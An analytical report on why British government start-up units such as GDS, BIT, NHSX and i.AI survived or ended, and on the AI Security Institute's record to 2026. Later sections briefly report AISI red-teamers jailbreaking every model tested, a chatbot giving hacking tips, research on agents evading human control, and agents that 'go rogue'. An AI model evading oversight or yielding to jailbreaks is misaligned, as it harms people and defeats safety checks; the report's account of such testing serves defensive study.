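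Bingham left at the end of 2020, when the first vaccines were already in use. The taskforce continued under other chairs until the autumn of 2022, about two and a half years after it began. The UK Health Security Agency, the public body responsible for protecting people against infectious diseases, took over the supply of Covid vaccines. The Office for Life Sciences, a government team that works with the medical industry, took over much of the work on manufacturing and research.

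The taskforce ended because the emergency had eased, most adults had been vaccinated and a permanent body seemed able to do the remaining work, not because it had failed or lost to a rival. The clear goal that had made its budget easy to defend in 2020 also made it easy to say in 2022 that the job was finished. Dispersing the taskforce kept the vaccine contracts going but broke up a rare mixture of investors, industry specialists and officials.

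AISI's predecessor copied the Vaccine Taskforce's outside chair and direct line to the prime minister, but it could not copy its goal. No number of safety tests would finish the job, because developers keep releasing new models. AISI is therefore less likely than the Vaccine Taskforce to close because it has succeeded, but it also has a harder time proving its success.

### NHSX

NHSX opened in July 2019 to lead digital policy in the English health service. Matt Hancock, then health secretary and previously the minister for GDS, sponsored it. Matthew Gould, a former diplomat who had run digital policy at DCMS, became its chief executive.

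Hancock wanted a single team to set direction, but NHSX was a joint unit of the health department and NHS England, the body that ran the health service. Its staff came from both organisations, and it had no separate legal identity. Another public body, NHS Digital, still built and ran many of the national systems. NHSX therefore had to lead larger organisations that it depended on for staff and money.

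Hancock resigned in June 2021. That November his successor, Sajid Javid, accepted a review by Laura Wade-Gery, the chair of NHS Digital, which recommended merging NHSX and NHS Digital into NHS England. NHSX's staff and functions moved into NHS England's transformation directorate in early 2022, and the NHSX name disappeared. Gould left to run the Zoological Society of London. NHS Digital merged into NHS England a year later.

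Hancock left about five months before the decision, which fits the idea that a unit is in danger once its sponsor has gone. There was a case for the merger even if he had stayed. Three national bodies shared responsibility for health technology, so a hospital could reasonably ask which one was in charge, and NHSX had added to this confusion although it was supposed to resolve it.

NHSX is the clearest example of absorption among these units. Like i.AI, it worked alongside a larger public body that already had engineers and products, so a minister who wanted a simpler structure had an obvious place to put either unit. In March 2025 the government announced that it would abolish NHS England, which had absorbed NHSX.

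### The Prime Minister's Delivery Unit

Tony Blair set up the Delivery Unit, the oldest of the four, after the June 2001 election because he thought public services had improved too slowly in his first term. Michael Barber, who had led a similar effort on school standards in the education department, ran it until 2005. His staff of around 40 included career officials and people from consultancies and local government.

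The Prime Minister's Delivery Unit tracked a few of Tony Blair's priorities, such as hospital waiting times and school results, and tried to find out early where progress had stalled. Blair then held regular meetings at which he questioned the responsible minister about the figures. The unit did not deliver services or control budgets, but it had influence because departments knew Blair would read what it wrote.

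Gordon Brown kept the unit when he replaced Blair in 2007, though it had seemed likely to close once its sponsor left. It closed in 2010, after about nine years, when the coalition had taken office. The new government disliked Labour's system of central targets, which the unit had spent years monitoring.

The government soon needed this work again. Within about two years the Cabinet Office had a new Implementation Unit, which checked whether departments were carrying out the coalition's priorities. In 2021 Johnson, a Conservative, revived Labour's delivery unit as the No. 10 Delivery Unit after asking Barber, its original head, for advice.

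The Delivery Unit looks like an exception to Greasley and Hanretty's finding that ideological distance made no difference, though a single case cannot overturn a result from 723 bodies. It also worked more closely with the prime minister than most of those bodies did. AISI's technical work makes it less of a symbol of one party's methods, but its 2026 move to the Cabinet Office brings it closer to the prime minister and so makes it more like the units that a new government may want to replace.

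### The six units compared

The third column shows how long each unit was separate within central government, so it excludes the time after BIT became a company and after i.AI became part of GDS.

| Unit | First main sponsor | Separate unit in government | What triggered the change | Where people and functions went | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery Unit | Tony Blair | 2001–2010 | New government opposed to central targets | Staff dispersed; later central units revived the work | Closed, then re-created |
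| BIT | David Cameron, then Francis Maude | 2010–2014 | Maude and BIT's founder wanted it to grow outside | A company, which Nesta later bought in full | Spin-out |
| GDS | Francis Maude | 2011 to now | Loss of sponsor and resistance from departments | Policy and strategy went elsewhere and partly returned | Decline, partial recovery |
| NHSX | Matt Hancock | 2019–2022 | Review of overlapping health technology bodies | NHS England | Absorption |
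| Vaccine Taskforce | Boris Johnson | 2020–2022 | End of the emergency | UK Health Security Agency and Office for Life Sciences | Dispersed after success |
| i.AI | Oliver Dowden | 2023–2025 | New government's merger of digital teams | GDS, with the team and name largely intact | Partial absorption |

In all six cases, much of the work continued in some form. Only GDS is still a separate unit in central government under its original name, and it has lost and regained important powers. The units that ended did so for different reasons. A unit that avoids GDS's fights with departments may still close because its task is complete, as the Vaccine Taskforce did, or because another body does similar work, as with NHSX.

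### How the choice of cases could mislead

Two of the six units (33%), GDS and the Delivery Unit, lasted five years as separate parts of central government, compared with the 68% that Greasley and Hanretty's average implies for public bodies in general. If every unit had a 68% chance of lasting five years, two or fewer would do so in about 9% of samples of six. The result is some evidence that start-up units are shorter-lived than other public bodies, but chance could plausibly explain it.

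Including i.AI also makes the record look worse, because a unit founded in 2023 can already have ended but cannot yet have lasted five years. Counting i.AI but not AISI, which was founded in the same year and is still separate, biases the comparison towards early endings. Without i.AI, two of the five units lasted five years, and the probability of a result that low rises to about 19%.

Fame is another source of bias. People still write about GDS and BIT because they became well known and foreign governments copied them. Far fewer remember the Incubator for Automation and Innovation, although it was working in the Cabinet Office as recently as 2022. If many start-up units disappear as quietly, the famous cases make such units look more durable and influential than they usually are.

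The Vaccine Taskforce is an especially risky model because its admirers chose it after it had succeeded. NHS Test and Trace, the programme to find and isolate people with Covid, began in the same spring and also had an outsider in charge, a huge budget and Johnson's support. In 2021 Parliament's Public Accounts Committee could find no clear evidence of how far it had reduced infections. Ministers who launch taskforces rarely mention it. Comparing the two programmes weakens the case that freedom and money produced the vaccine result, and the scientists who made vaccines that worked might deserve more of the credit.

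The six cases are also a poor test of whether sponsors matter. All six units had a powerful sponsor at the start, so they cannot show what happens to a unit without one. British ministers change jobs so often that a unit's end will almost always come soon after somebody important has left. Cases in which a sponsor left and the unit carried on, as the Delivery Unit did in 2007, are more informative.

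A better sample would start with every central unit that ministers announced as a taskforce, incubator or start-up over a fixed period and follow each one, including those that were unremarkable, dropped out of public view or never hired anyone. Until someone compiles such a list, the case histories are more useful for showing how a unit can end than for estimating how likely each ending is.

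## Audits and trials of what the units achieved

James and colleagues found that British executive agencies that missed their targets were no more likely to close than others. If the same is true of start-up units, good results would not have protected GDS, BIT or i.AI. Testing this requires reliable figures for the units' results, and most of the well-known ones come from the units themselves, though outsiders have checked some. The National Audit Office, which audits central government for Parliament, examined GDS's savings or projects at least four times between 2013 and 2019, and two economists have pooled the results of the trials run by BIT's American office.

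### How GDS counted its savings

In *How digital and technology transformation saved £1.7bn last year* (2015), the Government Digital Service (GDS) made its most widely quoted claim, that digital and technology work across government saved £1.7 billion in the financial year 2014–15. GDS put the savings over three years at £3.56 billion, and credited its own work with about £600 million of the £1.7 billion.

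| Source of GDS's savings, 2014–15 | £ million |
|---|---|
| Spending controls | 391.0 |
| Public Services Network, a shared government network | 103.8 |
| GOV.UK | 61.5 |
| Verify | 36.5 |
| Redesigned online services, where not counted elsewhere | 7.3 |

About 65% of the total came from GDS's power to refuse or trim departments' IT plans. The redesigned services, which did much more for GDS's reputation, contributed about 1%.

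GDS calculated savings from spending controls by comparing the forecast a department first submitted with the one GDS approved. If a department asked for £10 million and GDS approved £7 million, GDS counted £3 million as saved. But the department might still overspend later, or might have asked for more than it expected to get. The National Audit Office's *The 2012-13 savings reported by the Efficiency and Reform Group* (2013) noted that these claims were less certain than claims based on cash that departments had stopped spending, because they measured changes in planned spending.

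A year later the auditors checked a sample and found that in many cases GDS had not followed its own method (National Audit Office, *The 2013-14 savings reported by the Efficiency and Reform Group*, 2014). For one contract, GDS had at first left out the cost of customised software support. After GDS corrected the errors, its claim for that year was £91 million, and the auditors thought the savings were probably still significant.

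The savings claimed for the following year, 2015–16, were more than four times as large, at £339 million. The government's internal auditors gave this figure only "moderate assurance" because nobody could confirm the savings until the projects had finished.

The size of the claimed savings also depends on the baseline. GDS measured the £1.7 billion against spending in 2009–10, as the Cabinet Office did for its wider efficiency programme. When the Cabinet Office instead compared 2015–16 with the year before, its overall claim fell from about £18 billion to £3.3 billion, according to Civil Service World's *"Straightforward" Whitehall savings achieved, says Cabinet Office*.

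GDS probably still paid for itself. It claimed £1.3 billion in savings from spending controls over the five years to April 2016. The National Audit Office had judged in January 2013 that only 41% of such savings were likely to last. If that share held for the whole period, a little over £500 million of the savings lasted, while GDS's budgets for the same five years totalled about £305 million. This excludes departments' compliance costs, which may have been considerable. In 2015–16, requests for up to £1 million took up 47% of the control team's time and produced 1% of the savings.

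### The 2017 audit

The National Audit Office's *Digital transformation in government* (2017) is the fullest outside assessment of GDS's early years. It credits GDS with changing how government approached technology. GOV.UK had shown that common standards could spread quickly, and departments had widely adopted GDS's method of building software in small steps and testing it with users.

The results were weaker for the 25 "exemplars", heavily used services that GDS and departments chose to redesign from start to finish by March 2015. By then 15 were live and five more were in public trials. For the 22 services with data, GDS estimated that benefits would exceed costs over ten years in 12 cases and fall short in ten.

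In nearly two-thirds of the exemplars, the new online service had not changed the older systems behind it or made them more efficient. People could fill in a much better form, but staff still had to process it the old way. The Cabinet Office had refused to release GDS's review under freedom of information law, so outsiders first learned of these findings from the auditors two years later (Computer Weekly's *Can GDS avoid becoming just another Whitehall silo?*).

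GDS also aimed to reduce the government's dependence on a few big IT suppliers. It opened new routes for small firms to sell to government, but the National Audit Office found that large companies still received 94% of the spending in 2015–16, only one percentage point less than three years earlier.

Some savings appeared in departments' own accounts. *Making a success of digital government*, by Andrews, Thornton and colleagues, reports that a supplier quoted the Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency £26 million for two services. The agency built both in-house, along with two others, for less than £5 million. Andrews and colleagues also put the 19% cut in the agency's operating costs, which GDS's founder often cited, at £78 million. The agency's staff costs rose over the same period. Andrews and colleagues found savings elsewhere in government too, but describe most of the savings they found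 as small.

The auditors concluded that digital transformation had "a mixed track record across government". This judgement applied partly to departments, which owned the old systems and often resisted replacing them, but also to GDS's own products, most of all Verify.

### Verify

Verify relied on commercial firms to check people's identities and was supposed to give each person one login that worked across government. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into Verify* (2019) shows that Verify fell far short of GDS's projections.

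| Measure | GDS's projection | Position in early 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| People signed up | 25 million by 2020 | 3.6 million |
| Government services using it | 46 by March 2018 | 19 |
| Sign-ups that succeeded at the first attempt | 90% | 48% |
| Benefits over the four years to 2019–20 | £873 million | £217 million |

Verify and the programme that preceded it had cost at least £154 million by September 2018, or roughly £43 for each person who had signed up. The auditors could not validate even the reduced estimate of benefits. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, also sceptical of GDS's figures, pointed out in *Government flagship digital identification system failing its users* that GDS had once expected £2.5 billion of benefits over ten years but had since cut this to £366 million over Verify's lifetime.

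Low take-up made Verify expensive and harder for GDS to fund. GDS expected the price of each check to fall as more people signed up, but too few did, and the average price stayed above £20. GDS therefore had to subsidise departments, and most did not pay even the subsidised price. The tax authority paid £6.7 million, but no other department paid anything between 2016–17 and 2018–19.

GDS's savings claim for 2014–15 included about £36 million that the Department for Work and Pensions had supposedly saved on identity checks, according to UKAuthority's *Audit shows £1.7 billion in reduced costs for 2014-15 against 2009-10*. The claim looks worse because by 2019 only 38% of Universal Credit claimants could prove their identity online through Verify, and departments were doing more checks by hand than they had planned. The department may have avoided the cost of building a system, but it lacked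 one that worked for most of its claimants.

Departments' resistance explains some of this failure. At least 11 of the 19 services offered another way to log in, which gave people less reason to use Verify. But resistance cannot explain why about half of those who tried to sign up failed at the first attempt. The government's project reviewers called Verify an "innovative technical success" in 2017, but by July 2018 they were recommending closing it as quickly as practicable. In October 2018, after more than 20 reviews of the programme, the Cabinet Office announced that it would stop funding Verify in March 2020.

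### A reminder letter as an experiment

BIT's results are easier to check than GDS's because BIT ran randomised trials with a comparison group, while GDS had to guess what a department would otherwise have spent.

The best-known example concerns people who were late paying their tax. *The behavioralist as tax collector* (Hallsworth, List and colleagues, 2017) reports two experiments with more than 200,000 people in the UK. Michael Hallsworth, the lead author, worked for BIT. HMRC sent some people its standard reminder and others a version with an added message, such as the fact that most people pay on time. The researchers checked HMRC's records to see who paid. Letters that mentioned other people's behaviour raised the payment rate. Wording that stressed losses did no better than wording that stressed gains.

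To illustrate such a trial with invented numbers, suppose HMRC sends the old letter to 10,000 people and the new one to another 10,000, chosen at random. Within a month, 1,720 people in the first group pay and 1,860 in the second, a difference of 1.4 percentage points. If the letters were equally good, chance would typically produce a difference of about half a point either way, so a gap of 1.4 points is unlikely to be luck.

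The value of such a result is harder to judge. NBER's *Innovative Ways to Increase Tax Compliance* describes the aim as speeding up payment, and lists procrastination among the main reasons people pay late. Some people who responded to the new letter would presumably have paid a few months later anyway. In those cases the government gained some interest and avoided the cost of chasing the debt, which is worth much less than the tax itself. Counting the whole payment as a gain therefore overstates the benefit, though the change was cheap enough for even a small gain to be worthwhile.

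The message about other people's behaviour has also not worked everywhere. Larkin et al. (2019), who tested similar letters on people who owed council tax, cite two earlier studies in which such messages failed to raise payment. *What motivates people to pay their taxes?*, a later paper by several of the same researchers (Floyd, Hallsworth and colleagues), finds that messages about monitoring and enforcement had the most influence on whether people paid. That would limit how far the results apply to bodies that cannot impose penalties.

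Other British results did not depend on a penalty. In the jobcentre trial that began in Loughton, advisers stopped asking jobseekers what they had done to find work in the past week and asked what they planned to do in the next one. Halpern reports that people returned to work two to four days sooner. Moldova later tried the same change, and a result that holds up in several countries is stronger evidence than a single large effect. Jobseekers there were about 5% more likely to be off benefits after three months.

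Halpern claimed that behavioural science had produced at least half a dozen policies worth more than £1 billion each, in fields including pensions and sugary drinks. He credited these to the whole discipline, so BIT's own share is unclear. The pensions example may be automatic enrolment, which Parliament legislated for in 2008, two years before BIT existed. Halpern was more cautious about ordinary trials, estimating that fewer than one in four interventions succeed.

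### How big is a typical nudge?

A few famous trials cannot show how well a nudge unit usually does, because people write about the successes. DellaVigna and Linos (2022) avoided this problem by obtaining every trial run by BIT's North American office, which worked mainly with city governments, and by the US federal government's Office of Evaluation Sciences. Their paper, *RCTs to Scale*, analysed 126 trials covering 23 million people and compared them with nudge trials published in academic journals.

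Nudges reported in the journals raised the share of people who did what the researchers wanted by an average of 8.7 percentage points. The two units' nudges raised it by an average of 1.4 points, about a sixth as much. That was still an 8% increase over the share who did so without a nudge.

DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, which small samples made worse. Differences in the nudges account for most of the rest. For example, the academic studies more often involved in-person contact, while the units relied more on letters and emails.

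The working-paper version of *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2020) reports that the median treatment group had 10,006 people in the units' trials and 484 in the trials published in journals. If the invented tax trial had only 484 people in each group, chance would typically produce a gap of about 2.5 points between the two letters, and a difference would have to be nearly five points to be statistically significant. A letter with a true effect of 1.4 points could pass that test only if chance made its effect look more than three times as large as it was. If journals mostly publish trials that pass, most of the effects they report will be flukes or come from unusually strong nudges.

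The units did not have this problem, because they recorded every trial whatever the result. Their staff also seem to have known roughly how well nudges work. When DellaVigna and Linos asked people to predict the units' average effect, the median guess was 4 percentage points overall and 1.95 among people who ran nudges professionally.

These findings are only indirect evidence about the British team. BIT's American office shared its parent's methods, and its trials had an average effect of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 1.0 for the federal unit, a difference that could easily be chance. An ordinary British letter trial probably also moved behaviour by a point or two, and the famous ones probably overstate the average. But the American trials ran from 2015 to 2019, after BIT had left the British government, and they include none of the work with HMRC that made it famous.

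The sample also leaves out changes to defaults, which tend to have larger effects. DellaVigna and Linos think 1.4 points is probably a lower bound on what behavioural science can do, partly for this reason and partly because a government can test several versions and keep the best. At least one of them disclosed a financial relationship that may be relevant to the research. However, *Scaling Nudges* (2025) describes growing doubts about whether nudges can make a meaningful difference, because results have varied between trials and effects at scale have been smaller than expected.

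### What the AI pilots delivered

The evidence on AI tools in British public services is much less precise. The Government Digital Service's *What we learned from the Prime Minister's AI Exemplars programme* (2026) reviews projects across several departments, so its findings are only partly about i.AI. It is also a self-assessment, since GDS supported the programme and i.AI is part of GDS.

GDS reports that AI tools had summarised more than 150,000 meetings in the probation service and that an NHS fund for AI diagnosis had supported millions of scans. DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), an update on the government's AI programme, puts the number of AI-assisted chest X-rays at 2.4 million, a third of the NHS total. These figures show that people used the tools, but not how much time they saved or whether patients got better care. A good test of the probation tool would compare officers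 who had it with similar officers who did not, and would include the time spent correcting its mistakes.

The problems GDS admitted in the review are more informative than the successes it reported, because it had little reason to exaggerate the problems. Departments could run pilots, but turning a pilot into a normal service was slow and took a lot of staff time. Teams struggled to show early on that their projects were worth the money, and several departments duplicated one another's work. GDS decided to focus on a smaller number of large projects.

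This finding is awkward for i.AI, which builds quick prototypes. GDS now thinks the main obstacles come later, in buying, data and adoption, and even an excellent prototype would not have removed them.

### Did results decide what happened to the units?

The table sets each major change beside what people in government could have known about the unit's results at the time.

| Date | What happened | Results by then |
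|---|---|---|
| February 2014 | BIT left government | Passed its 2012 review; several successful trials |
| Summer 2015 | GDS lost its founders and much of its authority | Its highest reported savings so far; exemplars mixed |
| June 2018 | GDS lost identity policy | Verify far behind its targets |
| 2021 | GDS lost strategy and spending controls | Large reported savings from controls; Verify had failed |
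| January 2025 | i.AI joined GDS, which regained spending controls | i.AI about 14 months old; GDS's case for controls well established |

Politics explains the timing of GDS's decline in 2015 better than performance does. Ministers had just credited GDS with saving £391 million through spending controls, the most it had claimed until then. They may also have known that nearly half of the assessed exemplars would not repay their costs. But the Treasury raised GDS's budget a few months later, which it is unlikely to have done if those exemplars were the reason GDS lost authority. The claimed savings may have helped GDS get the increase, but not the support of the largest departments. GDS claimed even more, £450 million, for 2016–17, when departments were reportedly trying to break it up (Government Digital Service's *How GDS is saving money and thousands of hours* (2018)).

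Performance is a better explanation for GDS's loss of identity policy in 2018. Verify's low take-up had been visible since 2016, and the reviewers recommended closing the system a month after GDS lost the policy work. But performance does not fully explain the decision, because ministers left GDS in charge of Verify, the failing product.

The 2021 split of GDS is harder to interpret. Verify had probably damaged GDS's standing, but ministers also removed its spending controls, which had the best evidence of savings. The return of those controls in 2025 suggests that results can eventually influence such decisions.

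i.AI's performance explains almost nothing about the date of its merger, because the unit was too new to have much of a record. GDS published its review of the AI Exemplars 17 months after the merger.

BIT is the only unit whose results clearly affected its future, because it had to pass the 2012 review to stay open. Good results did not keep it in government, and it left when it did more because Maude wanted a successful mutual than because of those results.

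Outside evidence mostly came too late to influence these decisions. The National Audit Office published its main review of GDS in March 2017, when GDS already had its third leader. The tax-letter study appeared in a journal three years after BIT's spin-out. Ministers could have relied on unpublished information about performance, so the case that politics explains the decisions is strong but not conclusive.

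Results seem to have influenced individual products more than the units that made them. The government withdrew funding from GDS's Verify and closed i.AI's Redbox and three other AI pilots, but both units carried on.

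## The AI Security Institute's record from 2023 to 2026

AISI has outlasted two prime ministers, and in October 2026 the government promised it more money. It has coped better with losing a sponsor than GDS, which lost much of its authority within months of Maude's departure. AISI's main weakness, which no earlier unit had, is that it can test a new model before release only if the developer agrees, and the main developers are American. In September 2026 the White House asked two of them to make AISI wait for access.

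### Three prime ministers

Rishi Sunak traces the institute to a 2023 meeting in Downing Street with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. He recalled in an interview for The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that they told him the pace of AI development surprised even them. He lost office eight months after he launched the institute.

In August 2025 Keir Starmer appointed Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, as his AI adviser. She kept her job at the institute, which gave AISI a direct link to Downing Street. Soon afterwards a reshuffle replaced Peter Kyle with Liz Kendall as technology secretary and made Kanishka Narayan the minister responsible for AISI, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. The reshuffle did AISI no obvious harm, although the evidence on British agencies suggests that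 reshuffles can be more dangerous to them than elections.

Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, kept Narayan and gave him a seat at the Cabinet table, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. AISI therefore kept its minister through the change of prime minister, unlike GDS in 2016. In September, Burnham used a trip to the United Nations to promote AISI as a leader in AI regulation and safety, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

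These governments wanted different things from AISI, so it seems less tied to one politician's programme than the Delivery Unit was. A simpler explanation for its survival is that AI kept becoming more important, and any prime minister would have wanted a team that understood it. Burnham told MPs it was "unbelievable" how quickly the issue had grown since he took office (CNA, *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). AISI has not yet had to survive under a prime minister with little interest in AI.

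### The move to the Cabinet Office

When Burnham abolished DSIT, AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, along with responsibility for AI strategy and the use of AI in the public sector. He also created an Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which houses Downing Street and the core of the Cabinet Office. A new AI Taskforce inside that office runs the government's overall AI strategy and looks for ways to use AI for growth and better public services, while AISI still does the testing.

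The government's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, gives two main reasons. Ministers no longer saw technology as a separate sector of the economy, so they wanted DSIT's functions in the departments responsible for growth, culture and public services. They also wanted the centre of government to concentrate on the prime minister's priorities, one of which was AI.

Neither reason has much to do with testing models. The fact sheet mentions AISI only once, right after a passage about getting the civil service to use more AI. AISI seems to have moved because it was an AI team, much as i.AI moved in 2024 because it was a digital team.

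Dunlop thinks the whole reorganisation was a mistake. She argues that DSIT had struggled for influence at first but was becoming established when Burnham broke it up. Such changes can cost hundreds of millions of pounds once new IT systems, salary alignment and lost productivity are counted. DSIT had also been able to consider AI together with other new technologies and the infrastructure they need. Dunlop writes that if Burnham doubted the department was effective, he should have given it more backing.

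Her case is stronger for DSIT as a whole than for AISI, whose most important relationships are with AI companies and the security agencies. Being closer to the prime minister probably helps with both. But her warning about unclear responsibilities applies to AISI. Narayan now works for two departments, and the prime minister can get advice on AI from AISI, the AI Taskforce and his own AI adviser. If they disagree, he may not hear AISI's advice first.

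Four months after the announcement, the AI Security Institute still described itself on its website as part of DSIT. It had updated the list of leaders on the same page, so this was probably an oversight, but it may also mean that the administrative transfer was slow. i.AI's transfer to DSIT took about nine months.

### How much money AISI has

AISI's predecessor started with £100 million, and by 2025–26 AISI's annual budget was £66 million. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that the June 2025 spending review gave AISI £240 million.

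The £240 million was a small cut. DSIT (2025) planned to spend it over four years from 2026–27, at £60 million a year, "to maintain current operations". That is 9% less than the £66 million for 2025–26, before accounting for inflation. If prices rise by 2% a year, the £60 million planned for 2029–30 will buy about 16% less than £66 million did in 2025–26. AISI's website still listed £66 million a year in November 2026.

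The cut may never take full effect, because in October 2026 the Treasury announced an additional £120 million. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) gives no period for this money, although the Treasury promises the AI Economics Institute, a separate research body, £23 million "over the next three years" in the same release. If AISI's money also covers three years, starting in 2027–28, its budget will rise from £60 million to £100 million a year. If AISI has to spend it all in one year, its budget will triple and then fall back, which would make it awkward to fund researchers on two-year contracts.

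Even £60 million is a lot by international standards. WSOC-TV reports that AISI's American counterpart gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth as much. AISI also has priority access to publicly funded computing worth more than £1.5 billion.

Some of AISI's support now comes from outside government. The trade body techUK had asked for more AISI funding in its Budget submission, and its *Budget Bytes* (2026) counts the increase as a win. In February 2026 AISI announced the first 60 projects in its Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems behave as intended. Contributions from partners had brought the fund to £27 million. Downs expected agencies to become safer as they gained allies like these, though a few dozen research teams have little lobbying power.

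The Budget also created new bodies that work on AI risks. Larger organisations that did similar work absorbed both NHSX and i.AI, so it matters how much the new bodies' work overlaps with AISI's. The £100 million AI Biosecurity Lab will use AI to detect biological threats, whereas AISI tests whether a model could help someone create one. The £40 million National Agentic Security Unit, listed in Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026), is a closer match. It will investigate incidents in which AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, go rogue. AISI studies how agents evade human control, so the two will need many of the same specialists. AISI is older and has more money, so it would probably set the terms of any merger.

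### How many people work there

Published figures for AISI's staff differ. A New York Times article republished in The Star put the number at roughly 100 in May 2026. According to AISI's website, it has more than 100 technical staff, as well as policy, operations and strategy teams. Fernández Ashman (2026), in *CAIF Appoints First CEO*, writes that AISI grew "from dozens to hundreds of staff" in two years.

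The newspaper's figure probably covers only technical staff. If so, AISI's total is well above 100, but "hundreds" would be accurate only if it had about as many other staff as technical ones. The technical count is best for comparisons over time. It was just over 30 in May 2024, so it has roughly tripled.

AISI achieved this growth on public sector pay. Many of its staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies, according to The Star. Ian Hogarth, the chair, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic's value may since have risen more than 200-fold, and Hogarth called the decision to sell "expensive".

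Some staff describe their time at AISI as a "tour of duty", so they presumably expect to leave. At least two senior people announced their departures in 2026. Brigit Goebelbecker, who had worked on AISI's strategy for two years, left to run the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, announced in *Reflections on AISI* that he was moving back to California for family reasons and would start a non-profit for alignment research. Two departures are too few to estimate turnover, but Irving had shaped much of AISI's research since 2024. In November AISI's website listed two research directors among its leaders but no chief scientist.

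### Three directors

AISI has also had three directors. Oliver Ilott, the first, left in 2025 for a more senior post as DSIT's interim director general for AI. Adam Beaumont, previously chief AI officer at the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, replaced him as interim director and returned to GCHQ in August 2026. His successor was Henry de Zoete, a technology founder and former AI adviser to the prime minister who had helped set up the institute, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team*.

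AISI has had three directors in about three years. This high turnover left it with an interim director for most of a year. But the turnover looks very different from that at GDS in 2015, because several of AISI's early leaders stayed close to it. Ilott now runs the AI Taskforce. Leung is now AISI's vice-chair and a security adviser to the taskforce. Hogarth is still AISI's chair, and Nate Burnikell, the new chief strategy officer, has been there since it began.

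These connections should help if the AI Taskforce and AISI come into conflict. They also mean that AISI has lent some of its most experienced people to the centre of government. Leung has divided her time between the two since August 2025.

### From safety to security

When Kyle renamed AISI in February 2025, its work expanded in some areas but no longer covered bias. AISI set up a team with the Home Office to study criminal uses of AI, including the creation of child sexual abuse images. DSIT said AISI would also work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and build on the expertise of the National Cyber Security Centre.

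In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle argued that security would help growth because businesses will use AI only if they trust it. He gave the example of criminals who stole $25 million by impersonating bank officials with live deepfake video. He also thought scientists should not decide what counts as bias, because they are not politicians. That worry is reasonable for some questions, but a researcher can measure whether a model treats two groups differently and leave ministers to decide whether the difference is fair.

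The new name suggested a focus on criminals and hostile states, but Kyle warned in a letter to Parliament about the change that risks might also come "from the models themselves". In October 2025 a peer asked whether AISI would get binding regulatory functions. In reply, *AI Security Institute* (Lloyd, 2025) described its job as scientific research and included autonomous systems among the risks it studied. Beaumont's appointment that autumn strengthened AISI's connection with the intelligence agencies, but the institute kept researching loss of control.

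According to Irving, when AISI began to study how to control AI systems that might not behave as intended, no developer had deployed defences that it could test. Its researchers therefore simulated defences and attacked them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed monitoring of this kind. Irving does not claim that AISI caused this, and the companies had their own reasons to do it.

### What the tests found

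AISI published its first Frontier AI Trends Report in December 2025, based on two years of testing. The tests included cyber security tasks graded by the experience a person would need. Models completed under 9% of the apprentice-level tasks in 2023 and around 50% in 2025, according to DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. In 2025 a model completed an expert-level task for the first time, one that could require up to ten years' experience.

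AISI also measured how well companies protect their models against misuse. Its red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, timed how long it took to discover a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules. The time rose roughly 40-fold, from minutes to several hours, between one generation of models and the next. The red team still got past the protections of every model it tested. The 40-fold figure is uncertain because it depends on how quickly one team happened to find a weakness.

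AISI's most influential result so far came in April 2026. Anthropic had withheld its Mythos model from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit flaws in computer networks around the world. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get access for testing. One of its tests simulated a 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a skilled person about 20 hours. AISI found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete it much faster.

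The researchers had given Mythos explicit instructions and access to the system, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. The result therefore shows what such a model can do under those conditions, but not how often an attack on a well-defended company would succeed.

AISI published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. Within days Kendall and the security minister, Dan Jarvis, wrote to business leaders and asked boards to take cyber security more seriously. Ministers had AISI's findings in time to act on them, whereas GDS's main audit appeared two years after GDS lost Maude and Bracken.

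The UK ministers' *AI cyber threats open letter to business leaders* also shows how a technical finding can become a broader claim when it is presented to the public. In December, AISI had reported that the length of some cyber tasks models could complete by themselves was doubling about every eight months. The letter states that "frontier model capabilities" are now doubling every four months. At the eight-month rate, tasks become 2.8 times as long in a year, and at the four-month rate they become eight times as long. Both rates are very fast, but a model that can complete tasks eight times as long is not eight times as capable in general.

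It is harder to tell whether AISI has made AI safer. Xander Davies, who leads its red team, says companies try to fix the problems AISI finds and report back. His team broke through the protections on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and got it to give hacking tips. This is good evidence that AISI finds real weaknesses. But AISI cannot run a trial like BIT's, because there is no untested version of each model to compare with the one it tested.

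AISI also has less access to the models than it might like. It claims on its website to have "privileged access" to companies' development approaches, but The Star reports that its researchers are not told how the top models are trained. Both could be true if companies explain their protections but keep their training methods secret. Outsiders cannot check, because AISI shares much of its research only with companies and selected parts of government.

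### Did results earn AISI more freedom?

Irving writes that friction with the rest of government has "in many ways reduced over time", because people who use their freedom to get results tend to be given more of it. He also values being inside government. In his first days at AISI, officials asked him to check the technical wording of the safety commitments that AI companies were about to make at a summit in Seoul.

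His testimony deserves some weight because he has worked at both an AI company and AISI, and was leaving AISI when he wrote it. But he was also trying to recruit research directors, including his own replacement, and will continue to advise AISI, so he had good reason to emphasise the attractions of working there.

His explanation only partly fits the Civil Service Commission's special hiring approvals for AISI. AISI began negotiating them in 2024, when it had published few results, and the argument for them was urgency. A strong sponsor and an urgent problem may have secured AISI's first freedoms, and results may then have helped it keep them. Good results may help a unit get permission to hire faster, even if they do not protect it from closure.

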